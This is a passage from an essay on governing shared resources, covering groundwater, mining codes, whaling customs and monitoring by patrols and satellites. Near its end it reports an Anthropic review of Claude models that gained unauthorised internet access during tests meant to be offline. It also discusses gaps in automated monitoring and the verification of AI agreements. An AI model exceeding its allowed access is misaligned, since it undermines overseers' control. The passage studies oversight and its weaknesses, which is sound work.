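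The metropolitan reformers of the 1950s assumed that overlapping governments waste money. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University tested this assumption by comparing police departments that served similar neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. As Ostrom reports, they never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to residents. They then studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that departments in the same area rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments produced more with the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few.

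The last result covers only the best performers, so it does not show how the average or the worst department did. These police forces were also not rivals that had to restrain one another. But the studies are good evidence that having many authorities is not wasteful in itself.

Ostrom attributes several advantages to polycentric systems. People who run a small unit can use local knowledge and talk face to face. Larger units can deal with communities that don't contribute, with local tyrants and with discrimination, and can pay for scientific research. Advocates also value redundancy, because if one body fails, another can do its job. This doesn't fit well with the police findings, because departments that rarely duplicate a service have no ready replacement when one of them fails, though a neighbour might be able to expand.

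Ostrom writes in the abstract of *Polycentric Systems as One Approach for Solving Collective-action Problems* that successful systems tend to have small units nested in larger ones, but that not all such systems succeed. This fits the 77 commons cases, in which nesting had the weakest statistical support of any principle.

### Parallel trial and error

Separate authorities can also try different rules and copy what works. Blomquist argues that adopting a single programme for all of California would presume that people already know everything about groundwater. He prefers to let people in several places work on the problem, even though some will try bad ideas.

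The benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are ten separate resources, and any set of rules has a 20 percent chance of ruining the resource it governs. Each resource can have its own rules, or one authority can impose the same rules on all ten.

| | Ten independent sets of rules | One set of rules for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of resources ruined | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10 million | 20% |
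| Chance that at least one fails | 89% | 20% |

The chance that all ten fail independently is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. Independence makes total failure very unlikely and usually leaves some successes for the others to copy, although it does not reduce the average number of failures. Copying can then lower the failure rate, if the damage is repairable and people recognise it in time.

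The California basins learned from one another. Raymond Basin, the first to settle its water rights, later followed the Main San Gabriel Basin's example and replaced the state watermaster with a board of its own users. Lawsuits over water rights remained slow and expensive, but Blomquist (2016) notes that they generally got shorter as experience spread between basins.

The calculation assumes that the resources are separate and that their failures have no common cause. A 1 percent chance of a shock that ruins all ten together would raise the chance of total failure to just over 1 percent, about 100,000 times the original figure. The California basins were not independent, because water flowed between some of them, many relied on the same imports, and all operated under the same state law. In 1975 the California Supreme Court reversed a lower court's division of the water under the San Fernando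 Valley, which cast doubt on the method that several other basins had used. Copying also creates a common cause of failure, because a hidden flaw in a popular rule spreads to everyone who adopts it.

When actions are irreversible, a different row of the table matters. If any one failure is enough to ruin everyone's future, ten independent authorities have an 89 percent chance of disaster, compared with 20 percent for a single authority. To be as safe as the single authority, each of the ten would need a failure rate of about 2.2 percent. They might achieve this if they were much more competent or caught one another's mistakes in time. The single authority's chance of disaster might also be higher than 20 percent.

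### The state in the background

The water users of West Basin designed most of their own rules but depended on the state of California at almost every step. The state water agency provided the facts behind the settlement, and the state paid half of the watermaster's costs in the early years. A 1951 law protected the rights of users who switched to imported water. Two 1955 laws required large pumpers in four counties to report how much they took and allowed users to create replenishment districts. The state also paid for the first mile of the coastal barrier. Above all, it supplied a court that could bind Hawthorne. The Water Education Foundation's *Groundwater Adjudication* lists this power to compel users who refuse to limit their pumping among the contributions of courts.

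*Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) starts from a model by Lewis and Cowens of a fishery with no public institutions. Cooperation in the model can last indefinitely because if anyone overfishes once, everyone will overfish forever. The fishers must be identical, know everything relevant about the fishery, communicate perfectly, and be able to monitor one another's catches without cost or error. Blomquist and Ostrom think it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. Institutions can make up for some of what is missing, for example by establishing facts or by giving unequal users a way to share costs. Blomquist and Ostrom conclude that the ability to use, create and alter public institutions was critical in West Basin.

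West Basin's success is therefore mainly evidence about self-government under a state, though some of the methods might work without one. Rival powers could hire a neutral body to gather facts, and they could make promises that bind them only if enough others join. It is much harder to see how they would replace the court, at least against a holdout as strong as they are.

Even with this support, local management did not spread to every basin that needed it. Many California basins never had a court settlement, and users had overdrawn some of them for decades. According to the Water News Network's *UC Santa Cruz Researchers Evaluate Groundwater Supply and Management*, a study for the state's water board found that court settlements more often aimed to resolve conflicts between users than to make water use sustainable. In 2014, during a severe drought, the state passed a law that requires local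 agencies to manage groundwater sustainably under state oversight.

McGinnis accepts that higher authorities may need to coordinate the others, perhaps with some coercion, but warns that too much coercion could do harm. He also concedes that global governance falls well short of what Elinor and Vincent Ostrom envisaged.

### The Colorado River

A similar, larger dispute now concerns the Colorado River, which supplied some of the water that made West Basin's settlement possible. Seven US states share the river with Mexico and thirty tribes, and about 40 million people depend on it. The states negotiated for years over how to operate the river after 2026, but by June 2026, in the river's worst water year on record, their talks were deadlocked. The federal Bureau of Reclamation then announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states could not agree (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose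 New Framework on Colorado River*).

They did not agree, and the bureau published its plan on 31 July. The mandatory cuts fall on Arizona, California and Nevada. According to Hager (2026), in *There's a new Colorado River plan after years of negotiations*, the four upstream states, Colorado, Utah, New Mexico and Wyoming, do not face them for now. In *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Interior announced the final decision on 21 August, just after the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, reached record lows.

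Nevada sued within days. Its share of 300,000 acre-feet could fall by up to 213,556 acre-feet, or 71 percent, according to *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026). Arizona, which faces the deepest near-term cuts, moved to join the suit in October. By 6 November, the federal government had asked for more time to answer, according to *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (Klepp, 2026).

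In West Basin, the threat of an imposed cut pushed the users into an agreement. The 1952 proposal alarmed most of the large pumpers there. A similar threat failed on the Colorado, perhaps because the burden was so uneven. A state that expects an imposed plan to spare it has little reason to make concessions, and a state that expects to do badly may hope for better from a court, though that hope could be mistaken. In KUER's *'Everybody loses' if Colordao River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say* (2026), Anne Castle, a former chair of the Upper Colorado River Commission, calls it "very risky business" to leave such decisions to the Supreme Court.

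Although the talks failed, the river has not become open access. The federal government operates the dams that form the two reservoirs, so it can still control how much water leaves them while the states argue. Independent powers with no authority above them would lack this fallback in a similar deadlock.

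## Property rules made without a state by miners, settlers and whalers

Nineteenth-century gold miners, squatters and whalers divided valuable resources under their own rules. Unlike the water users of West Basin and the Colorado River, they often had no state within reach, or had one that could not make them obey. The miners and squatters were also newcomers, so they lacked the long acquaintance that helped the herders of Törbel.

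### The code of a mining district

James Marshall found gold at a Californian sawmill on 24 January 1848, nine days before the treaty that made California American territory. Umbeck (1977) describes in *The California Gold Rush* how little law the miners encountered. The military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican mining laws in February without replacing them. He could hardly have enforced a new law, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and kept deserting for diggings where a man might make $20 a day. Until 1866 every miner was technically trespassing on federal land.

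In 1848 the miners managed with very few rules. Fewer than 10,000 people were spread over a gold field of more than 10,000 square miles, so anyone who found a spot crowded could move upstream. A tool left in a hole showed that its owner was coming back. Nearly every miner carried a gun, but Mason reported very little crime.

Tens of thousands more people arrived in 1849, and Umbeck uses a model of open access to explain what followed. Suppose each miner on a gravel bar makes $20 a day, less $1 for every miner there, and could earn $5 a day elsewhere. Eight miners make $12 each, which is $56 a day more in total than they could earn elsewhere. But a ninth can still make $11, so he joins them, and others follow until there are fifteen miners making $5 each. The bar then adds nothing to what the men could have earned without it. As land becomes more valuable, both keeping people out and fighting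 over it become more worthwhile, so Umbeck has to assume that the costs of agreeing on rights and enforcing them rise more slowly than the land's value. The timing fits his theory, since he found no agreement from 1848 that gave individuals exclusive rights to a piece of gold land, but many from 1849 onwards.

A typical agreement began with a quarrel between neighbours whose diggings had started to meet. Someone called a miners' meeting, which elected a chairman, fixed the boundaries of a mining district and voted on a code. The code of Jackass Gulch, from late 1849, let each person hold one claim, at most 100 feet square, by occupying it. Anyone who bought a claim needed a bill of sale certified by two disinterested people. A jury of five settled disputes. Washing gold takes water, so during a dry spell a miner could keep his claim by posting a notice on it and renewing it every ten days.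 Once there was enough water, he lost the claim if he was away for five days without a good excuse, such as illness.

Later codes required more paperwork. The Kelsey district's 1856 code gave a miner five days to register a claim with an official recorder, who charged a dollar. It allowed only miners to serve as jurors, gave the discoverer of new ground an extra claim, and suspended the working requirement from July to November.

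### Guns, fairness and turnover

Umbeck had copies of nearly 200 codes, and in every case the miners had adopted the rules by majority vote. He argues that if miners were about equally able to shoot one another, the larger side would win a fight, so a vote produced the same result without a fight. On one rich river bar, latecomers outnumbered the men who had already taken all the ground. A meeting voted to cut the claims to forty feet, and the holders had to accept it.

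Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, think accounts like this leave out culture. In their view, the miners agreed quickly because they shared focal points, solutions so familiar that people expect one another to choose them. These included equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. Miners were willing to defend rules that seemed fair to them.

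Events on the river bar after the vote support both explanations. The miners registered and chose their new claims in order of arrival, until the ground ran out and many were left with nothing. A majority that relied on force alone could have taken the best ground for itself. Force probably explains why the majority could impose its will, and ideas of fairness probably explain why it still let the earliest arrivals choose first. But Andrea McDowell, a legal historian who compared several gold rushes, found that the rules for surface claims depended less on local culture than on how close the gold was to the surface. Mark Kanazawa, in *Efficiency and/or Fairness?*, adds that the Californian codes tried to let many people take part but also reflected the advantages of working on a larger scale.

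The economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright question whether the codes were mainly meant to protect owners, and suggest that they mainly kept the turnover of claims orderly. In a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), they examine 52 codes from 1850 to 1852, of which 42 had working requirements. Most claims were poor, and a miner usually worked one only long enough to find that out, then looked for a better one. Miners usually acquired a claim by "jumping" it, which meant taking over ground that its holder seemed to have abandoned. People without claims could vote at the meetings, and Clay and Wright argue that they would not have supported rules that let the first arrivals keep a whole district indefinitely.

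Clay and Wright's earlier paper, *Order Without Law?*, describes the result as chronic insecurity and litigation. Umbeck points out that miners still spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices and paid thousands for the richest claims. When the federal government offered them full legal title in 1866, hardly anyone applied. These findings are compatible if a claim was fairly safe while its holder was working it but open to challenge as soon as he stopped.

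The explanation that miners accepted the result of a vote because they could be forced to assumes that they were roughly equal in strength. Any miner could shoot any other, so fifty miners could overrule one. A post-AGI actor that could defeat all the others together would not have this reason to accept the result of a vote.

### The people outside the rules

The peace that Mason described was among miners. Umbeck's assumption that nobody had prior property rights in the gold fields is true only if one leaves out the people who already lived there. In 1848 many Native Californians also dug for gold. Some traders cheated them with false weights, but by autumn competition for their labour had raised their pay to about $20 a day.

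The gold rush also brought vigilante violence against California Indians. Madley, in *An American Genocide*, estimates that their population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. Newsweek reports his estimate that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 people in those years, and probably many more. These killings account for only part of the decline. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* describes forced labour, the kidnapping of children and widespread death from starvation and disease.

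The state did little to settle mining claims, but it actively helped kill Native people. According to Blakemore, California's governor set aside money to arm local militias. She quotes Madley's conclusion that the militia expeditions showed vigilantes that the state would reward them, and that vigilantes went on to kill at least 6,460 people. Umbeck notes that one of the few ways the state helped miners was by repaying what they had spent "defending themselves against Indians". The gold fields are therefore an imperfect example of order without a state, since public money helped miners remove the people with the oldest claim to the land.

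Foreigners had a weaker position than other miners. Eight of the 52 early codes restricted them, even though the rule that a miner must work his claim to keep it came largely from Spanish and Mexican law, as Clay and Wright note. In 1850 the state imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners, and the authorities could evict anyone who didn't pay. After merchants and newspaper editors protested, the legislature repealed the tax, then brought it back in 1852 at $3 a month. Chinese miners, who became the second-largest foreign group in western mining after the British, were among those taxed.

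### Claims clubs at the land auctions

In the Midwest, the federal government sold farmland at auction, but settlers often moved in before the sale, and a higher bidder could take a settler's cabin and ploughed fields along with the land. These squatters formed claims clubs, which kept a register of claims and settled disputes between members. At the auction, members did not bid against one another and threatened any outsider who bid on a registered claim. If this worked, each member bought his land at or near the minimum price.

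Donnel's *Pioneers of Marion County* reprints the resolutions of one Iowa club. Anyone who bought a settler's claim had to deed it back at once and wait three years for his money, without interest. The club also threatened to remove anyone who moved onto a member's claim, "peaceably if we can, forcibly if we must".

Historians long admired these clubs as examples of frontier democracy. Murtazashvili (2013), in *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights*, regards them as bidding cartels that deprived a weak federal government of revenue it needed for defence and education. He adds that concessions to squatters encouraged more squatting. Congress repeatedly passed supposedly temporary laws that let squatters buy their land cheaply, which gave later settlers reason to expect the same treatment.

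Open auctions are a debatable standard of efficiency, because a squatter who had improved his land might have to pay for his own work or lose it to a richer bidder. *History of Public Land Law Development* describes settlers at the Burlington sale in Iowa who worried about the many investors present and often lacked the money to buy their claims. Some club rules also required work on the land. One set quoted by the Encyclopedia Dubuque required a cabin or five acres of ploughed or fenced land, but it let each person claim 320 acres, twice what federal preemption law let a settler buy.

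In 1958 the historian Allan Bogue tested the claim clubs' reputation by comparing three surviving registers with county land records. Richards and Swierenga's *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856* reports his findings that members claimed more land than the law allowed, traded their claims freely and sometimes kept farmers off vacant land. At Fort Dodge, 255 members registered more than 83,000 acres, but only 68 of them ever bought any of the land they claimed. Most of the others must have been speculating or have given up.

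Richards witnessed the club's treatment of two families who tried to settle on vacant land its members had claimed. The federal land office accepted the families' applications in 1856, and nearly the whole club marched out to evict them. The first settler, Carr, and his wife stood armed at their cabin door, and he said he would shoot the first man inside the fence. The club left them alone. Its members then got close to the second settler, Busey, by persuading him to talk, and they seized, whipped, tarred and feathered him. A court later convicted the leaders but imposed only a nominal fine. Richards had been Carr's lawyer and was writing forty years later, so his account may be partial, but the land records support his view that most members were speculators.

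The clubs probably served both settlers and speculators, in proportions that varied by place. Three registers are too few to show what mix was typical. Neither group had much regard for the earlier inhabitants. Murtazashvili notes in *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* that settlers obtained legal title and self-government while the United States was forcing Indian nations into an inequitable property system.

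### Who owned a harpooned whale

Whalers are a harder case than miners or settlers because they came from several countries and hunted on seas that no state governed. One ship might harpoon a whale that broke free and died on another ship's line, and a single whale could be worth several times an American family's yearly income. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) uses court reports, seamen's journals and Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* to reconstruct how whalers decided who owned such a whale.

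| Custom | Where whalers used it | Who owned the whale |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish, loose-fish | Greenland | The ship whose line still held it; anyone, if it broke free |
| Iron holds the whale | American fisheries, especially for sperm whales | The ship that harpooned it first, while still in fresh pursuit |
| Equal shares | The Galápagos Islands | Half to the ship that first attached a float to it, half to the ship that took it |
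| Finder's reward | Cape Cod | The crew that killed it, who paid a small sum to whoever found it on the beach |

Ellickson argues that each custom suited the local prey. The right whales off Greenland were slow and fairly docile, so a line usually held, and everyone could see whether a whale was attached to a boat. Sperm whales were faster, fought harder and often swam in schools. Whalers could catch more of them by harpooning one, leaving it to tire while dragging a float, and going straight after the next. A rule that made ownership depend on an unbroken line would have discouraged this.

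He explains the customs by how close-knit the whalers were. Each knew enough about the others, and dealt with them often enough, that misconduct would hurt the offender. Captains came from a handful of ports, where they were exposed to gossip, and they visited one another's ships at sea. Whaling is therefore a less international example than it first appears. In about 1846, more than 700 of the world's roughly 930 whaling ships were American, and New Englanders had commanded many of the British ones.

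The historian Robert Deal doubts that the rules were so clear. In *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, he argues that British judges and lawyers helped to make the law of whaling rather than merely approving existing customs. He describes an 1812 dispute in which the crew of the *Resolution* helped another ship chase a harpooned whale. The other ship's harpoon came loose, and the *Resolution* took the whale. Its captain, William Scoresby, agreed with his crew that the whale was theirs by custom, but thought that as a matter of honour it belonged to the other ship, whose captain was his father. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011), Deal finds that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, settled their disputes case by case without a universal rule.

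Deal's evidence weakens the claim that fixed rules kept the peace, but he finds that the Okhotsk whalers were good at resolving disputes and that their close-knit community helped. He and Ellickson agree that people who expected to meet again could usually settle who owned a whale without a common government.

Whalers may have stopped expecting to meet again. All five reported American cases about the ownership of whales at sea came from the Sea of Okhotsk, and at least four concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when American whaling had begun to decline. Ellickson suggests that some captains expected to leave the industry soon and so had less to lose by cheating.

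### Whether clear rights would have saved the whales

Whalers' customs did nothing to conserve whales. They set no quotas and did not protect females or young, and Ellickson concedes that they made overhunting worse by helping competing ships to cooperate. He thinks informal customs were badly suited to limiting the catch, which would have required scientific knowledge and worldwide monitoring. New Englanders may also have gained by killing the whales quickly, before new competitors could reach them. British, Dutch and German ships were hunting bowheads, a kind of right whale, between Greenland and Spitsbergen by 1611. *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611–1911* (Allen and Keay, 2006) reports that no significant permanent population was left there by 1911.

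The miners' rules had the same limitation. None of the early code provisions that Clay and Wright list restricted how much gold anyone could take. This mattered less for gold, which is of little use in the ground, although the hydraulic mining that began in the 1850s did great environmental damage. Miners, squatters and whalers all found ways to divide a resource among people of roughly similar strength without constant fighting, but their rules only determined who could use it and did not keep the group from using it up.

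Defenders of property rights can reply that whalers had the wrong kind of ownership. A captain owned a whale only after harpooning it, so a whale he spared was left for the next ship. If he had owned a lasting share of the living population, he would have benefited from its growth. West Basin's recovery under transferable pumping rights supports this argument, but the whalers had neither a limit on the total catch nor a court to enforce one.

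Even a secure owner might not conserve a species that breeds slowly. In a simple example, a population of whales worth $100 million grows by 2 percent a year, so its owner can catch $2 million worth every year forever. If he kills them all and invests the money at 5 percent, he earns $5 million a year. Cherfas attributes this argument to the mathematician Colin Clark. The example leaves out the rising cost of finding the last whales, which can make it unprofitable to kill them all.

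In *Saving the Whales* (2004), Allen and Keay ask whether rules designed to maximise the profits of the early Dutch whaling industry would also have saved the eastern Arctic bowhead. The rules would have saved it under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, but not under historically more realistic ones. Even perfectly enforced, such rules would therefore probably not have been enough.

A market in whales might do better if people who want them alive can take part. Issues in Science and Technology's *Buying Whales to Save Them* defends a proposal for tradable whale shares, which conservationists could buy and leave unused. A living whale would then have value to some buyers beyond its future catch. The scheme would still need a limit on the total catch that binds every whaling country, and buyers able to outbid the whalers.

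Such a right also has to let its holder leave the resource unused. The mining codes penalized this. At Jackass Gulch, a miner who left his gold in the ground for five days when there was water to wash it could lose his claim to someone who would dig. If similar rules governed the resources of space, any power that waited during a long reflection would risk losing its share to one that did not.

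## Monitoring, from neighbours to satellites

A Valencian farmer waiting at his gate for the canal water can watch his neighbour with almost no effort, and he has reason to, because any extra water the neighbour takes comes out of the farmer's own turn. Users of a larger commons usually lack both the easy view and the incentive.

In the Hardin pasture example, an extra cow did 150 worth of damage. A herder who prevents that damage saves himself 15 if ten people share the pasture, but only 0.15 if a thousand do. Watching also takes more effort on the larger pasture, because he can't see most of the cattle. Large commons therefore tend to rely on paid monitors or instruments, which someone has to fund.

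For monitoring to work, someone must detect a breach, attribute it to the right party and respond, and the response must come before the harm is done. If each of these four steps has a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence works about 66 percent of the time.

### Paid monitors in 400 communities

Case studies of local commons could not establish whether monitoring itself causes success. To test this, Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues ran coordinated trials in six countries and published them in 2021. They randomly chose which communities would receive a monitoring programme. Purohit summarises the design in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*.

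| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
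| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The programmes trained local people and paid them to report on the resource for at least a year. Monitors shared their findings with other residents through meetings, posters or leaflets. In five countries, at least 80 percent of the communities monitored every quarter. Across all six, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and increased residents' knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. The reduction was largest where overuse was most severe. The effect on people's willingness to protect the resource varied, with an increase in Liberia and a decrease in Peru.

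In Brazil, few communities took up groundwater monitoring, and some of those stopped during the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (Cooperman, McLarty and Seim, 2021) found that uptake was less likely where leaders or residents had difficulty coordinating. Groundwater is also hard to measure, and the sensors did not work in every community.

The Ugandan trial revealed a different weakness, as its programme increased monitoring but had no statistically significant effect on overall forest use. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) describes how six monitors in each village walked set paths into the forest every month, recorded cut trees, grazing and charcoal burning, and presented the results at a village meeting. In the villages that received the programme, 74 percent of households said that somebody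 had measured the forest, compared with 28 percent elsewhere.

Satellite images suggest that some people may have moved their cutting elsewhere. Monitoring saved about 450 square metres of forest per village in the monitored area, though the evidence for this is weak. In forest that monitors rarely or never visited, villages with monitors lost an estimated 12,600 square metres more than villages without them. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute at least part of this extra loss to people avoiding sanctions. Displacement is unlikely to explain all of it, because the extra loss was 28 times the saving.

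In a University of Exeter news release, Eisenbarth suggested that monitoring might work better if it were more widespread or if villagers could not predict where the gaps were. Suppose monitors can cover only a fifth of a forest each month. If they always cover the same fifth, a villager can avoid them indefinitely. If they choose a new fifth at random each month, someone who cuts trees every month for a year has a 93 percent chance of being in the monitored part at least once, while someone who cuts only once has a 20 percent chance. Random inspection is much better at catching repeat offenders than at catching an actor who needs to break the rule only once.

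### Satellites over forest and sea

Satellites can cover areas that no patrol could, but somebody still has to act on what they detect. In a Rainforest Foundation US project in Peru, indigenous communities received monthly satellite alerts of tree loss, which paid monitors then investigated. The organisation reports that deforestation was 52 percent lower than in comparison communities in the first year and 21 percent lower in the second.

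In *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon*, Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) estimated that the programme saved 8.4 hectares of forest per community in the first year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a saving of 19.4 hectares to an extra loss of 2.6. The second-year estimate was 3.3 hectares and even less certain. The programme probably helped, especially since the estimated savings were largest in the most threatened communities, but the trial covered only 76 communities and could not rule out that it had no effect.

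Global Forest Watch's *Indigenous Communities Fend Off Invaders in the Peruvian Amazon* describes how a monitor named Teofilo confronted a man on recently cleared land and showed him the clearing on a satellite map. "The satellites are watching you," he warned. The area had little police presence, so the warning's effect depended mainly on what the man expected the community to do next.

Brazil's DETER system processes satellite images and sends near-real-time alerts of forest clearing to environmental authorities, which can impose fines. Its effect is hard to measure because inspectors go where deforestation is worst, so a simple comparison could suggest that inspections cause deforestation. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2019), in *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. Clouds hide clearings from the satellite, so a cloudier municipality receives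 fewer alerts and fewer inspections for reasons unrelated to how much people there want to clear. If clearing then increases, the lack of inspections is a likely cause. The comparison has to allow for rainfall, which comes with clouds and may affect clearing in other ways.

Assunção and colleagues found that monitoring and enforcement together reduced deforestation, and that displacement to neighbouring areas did not explain the reduction. This may differ from the Ugandan result because DETER covers the whole Brazilian Amazon, which leaves few predictable gaps. Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) estimated that a proposed 50 percent cut to the monitoring and enforcement budget could increase deforestation by 45 percent. The satellites would still have passed over the forest, but fewer inspectors would have followed up on the alerts.

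Attribution is harder at sea because a ship can leave before anyone arrives. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used neural networks to find vessels in satellite images from 2017 to 2021 and compared them with the positions that ships broadcast. About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. They were not necessarily fishing illegally, since many countries do not require every fishing boat to broadcast its position. A radar image can show that a vessel is there, but usually not who owns it or whether it has a licence. The method also misses most boats shorter than about 15 metres.

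### The source of a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer and was once widely used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries had agreed to end its production by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still release some, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, after 2012, although nobody had reported new production.

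CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and mixes throughout the atmosphere, so distant stations could detect the increase but not where it came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with computer models of the winds that had carried the gas there. It traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. There were too few stations near other possible sources to locate the rest. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had identified Chinese foam manufacturers that used the gas.

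China inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to about their 2008–2012 level. The timing and a similar fall in eastern China suggest that exposure and enforcement worked. This is one of the best examples of polycentric monitoring, because scientists and campaigners in several countries found a violation that no central inspectorate had noticed. But stopping it depended on a national government that had the power to close the factories and chose to act. The same evidence might have achieved much less if the offender had been a government determined to continue.

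Emissions also didn't drop until about six years after the increase began. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay because the damage built up gradually and would be limited if the emissions stopped. If the action were irreversible, an accurate finding six years later would be useful mainly as a record of what happened.

With methane, the main weakness is the response to detected leaks. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites to find large leaks from oil and gas sites and notifies the responsible governments and companies. It had sent more than 3,500 alerts in 33 countries, according to its October 2025 report, *An Eye on Methane*. The response rate had risen from 1 percent to 12 percent in a year, but a response does not mean that the leak has stopped. Stopping a leak often saves gas that the company could sell, so some recipients seem not to have acted even though they had a financial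 reason to.

### Ten false alarms for each real one

Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 sites, such as laboratories or data centres, and one violation occurs each year. The monitoring system detects 99 percent of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per site per year. It will produce about ten false alarms a year and about one real one, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. Most alarms are false, even though the system is accurate at any given site, because compliant sites outnumber the one in violation by almost 10,000 to one.

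| False-alarm rate per site per year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 91% |

How much false alarms matter depends on the response. Eleven inspections a year would be a small burden, even though most would clear an innocent party, but responding to every alarm with a military strike would mean attacking ten innocent sites for every guilty one. If a second, independent test had the same accuracy, about 99 percent of the alarms confirmed by both would be real. But tests that rely on the same satellite images or the same informant are not independent. Rivals may also disagree about whether to believe the second test, especially if one of them runs it.

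Missed violations are a separate problem. If one violation occurs each year, a system that catches 99 percent of violations has only a 37 percent chance of catching all of them over a century. Requiring two positive tests makes this worse, because a real violation then goes undetected if either test misses it. Missing one offence in a hundred is an excellent record for a fishery, but a single missed offence might be enough to end a long reflection.

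### Automated monitoring and agreements about AI

AI can search far more evidence than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude AI models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person reading one a minute during working hours would have needed about 77 years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

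An earlier and much smaller search had found only three incidents. It used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Reading the selected transcripts more carefully cannot correct that kind of error. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting transcripts for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Having a company's model review its own behaviour raises a further problem, since a flaw in the model could affect both the behaviour and the review.

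An agreement to limit dangerous AI development would require monitors to find out what companies and governments are doing with their computers. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they need large buildings, a lot of electricity and visible cooling equipment, but satellite images can't show what the chips inside are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to check, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protections for whistleblowers. If each method independently caught half of all violations, the six together would miss only one in 64. But many of the required technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and devices attached to declared chips cannot detect an undeclared facility.

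Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of high-end chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter and proposes monitoring any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would also ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ relevant calculations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 percent of capacity would need about five years to reach the ban's limit, which gives monitors time to notice a breach.

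This margin shrinks as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what about 2,900 do today. The trend may slow down, but any fixed limit would become less protective while the trend continued. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. Such research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, because the evidence might be a few pages of code. A finished model is also a file, so someone could copy it and run it at a different site from the one where it was trained.

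Biological weapons show how hard it can be to monitor small facilities. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, partly inside civilian institutes. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how much Western governments learned from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. By then the programme employed tens of thousands of people. An AI system that needed few human staff would give monitors fewer potential defectors.

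Monitoring AI for irreversible actions also has to detect them before they are complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately and distinguishes monitoring that reviews activity afterwards from safeguards that block actions, such as restricted computing environments. Reviewing records later can help prevent a second offence, but a long reflection would depend much more on safeguards that block the first. An independent actor would have to accept those safeguards on its own computers.

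### Whom the monitor answers to

Before the trial, the Ugandan villages lacked the accountable monitors that most successful local commons had. Three-quarters of the villages had patrols at least weekly, but outsiders who did not answer to the residents carried out most of them. Almost half the residents surveyed found it hard to judge the size of their forest.

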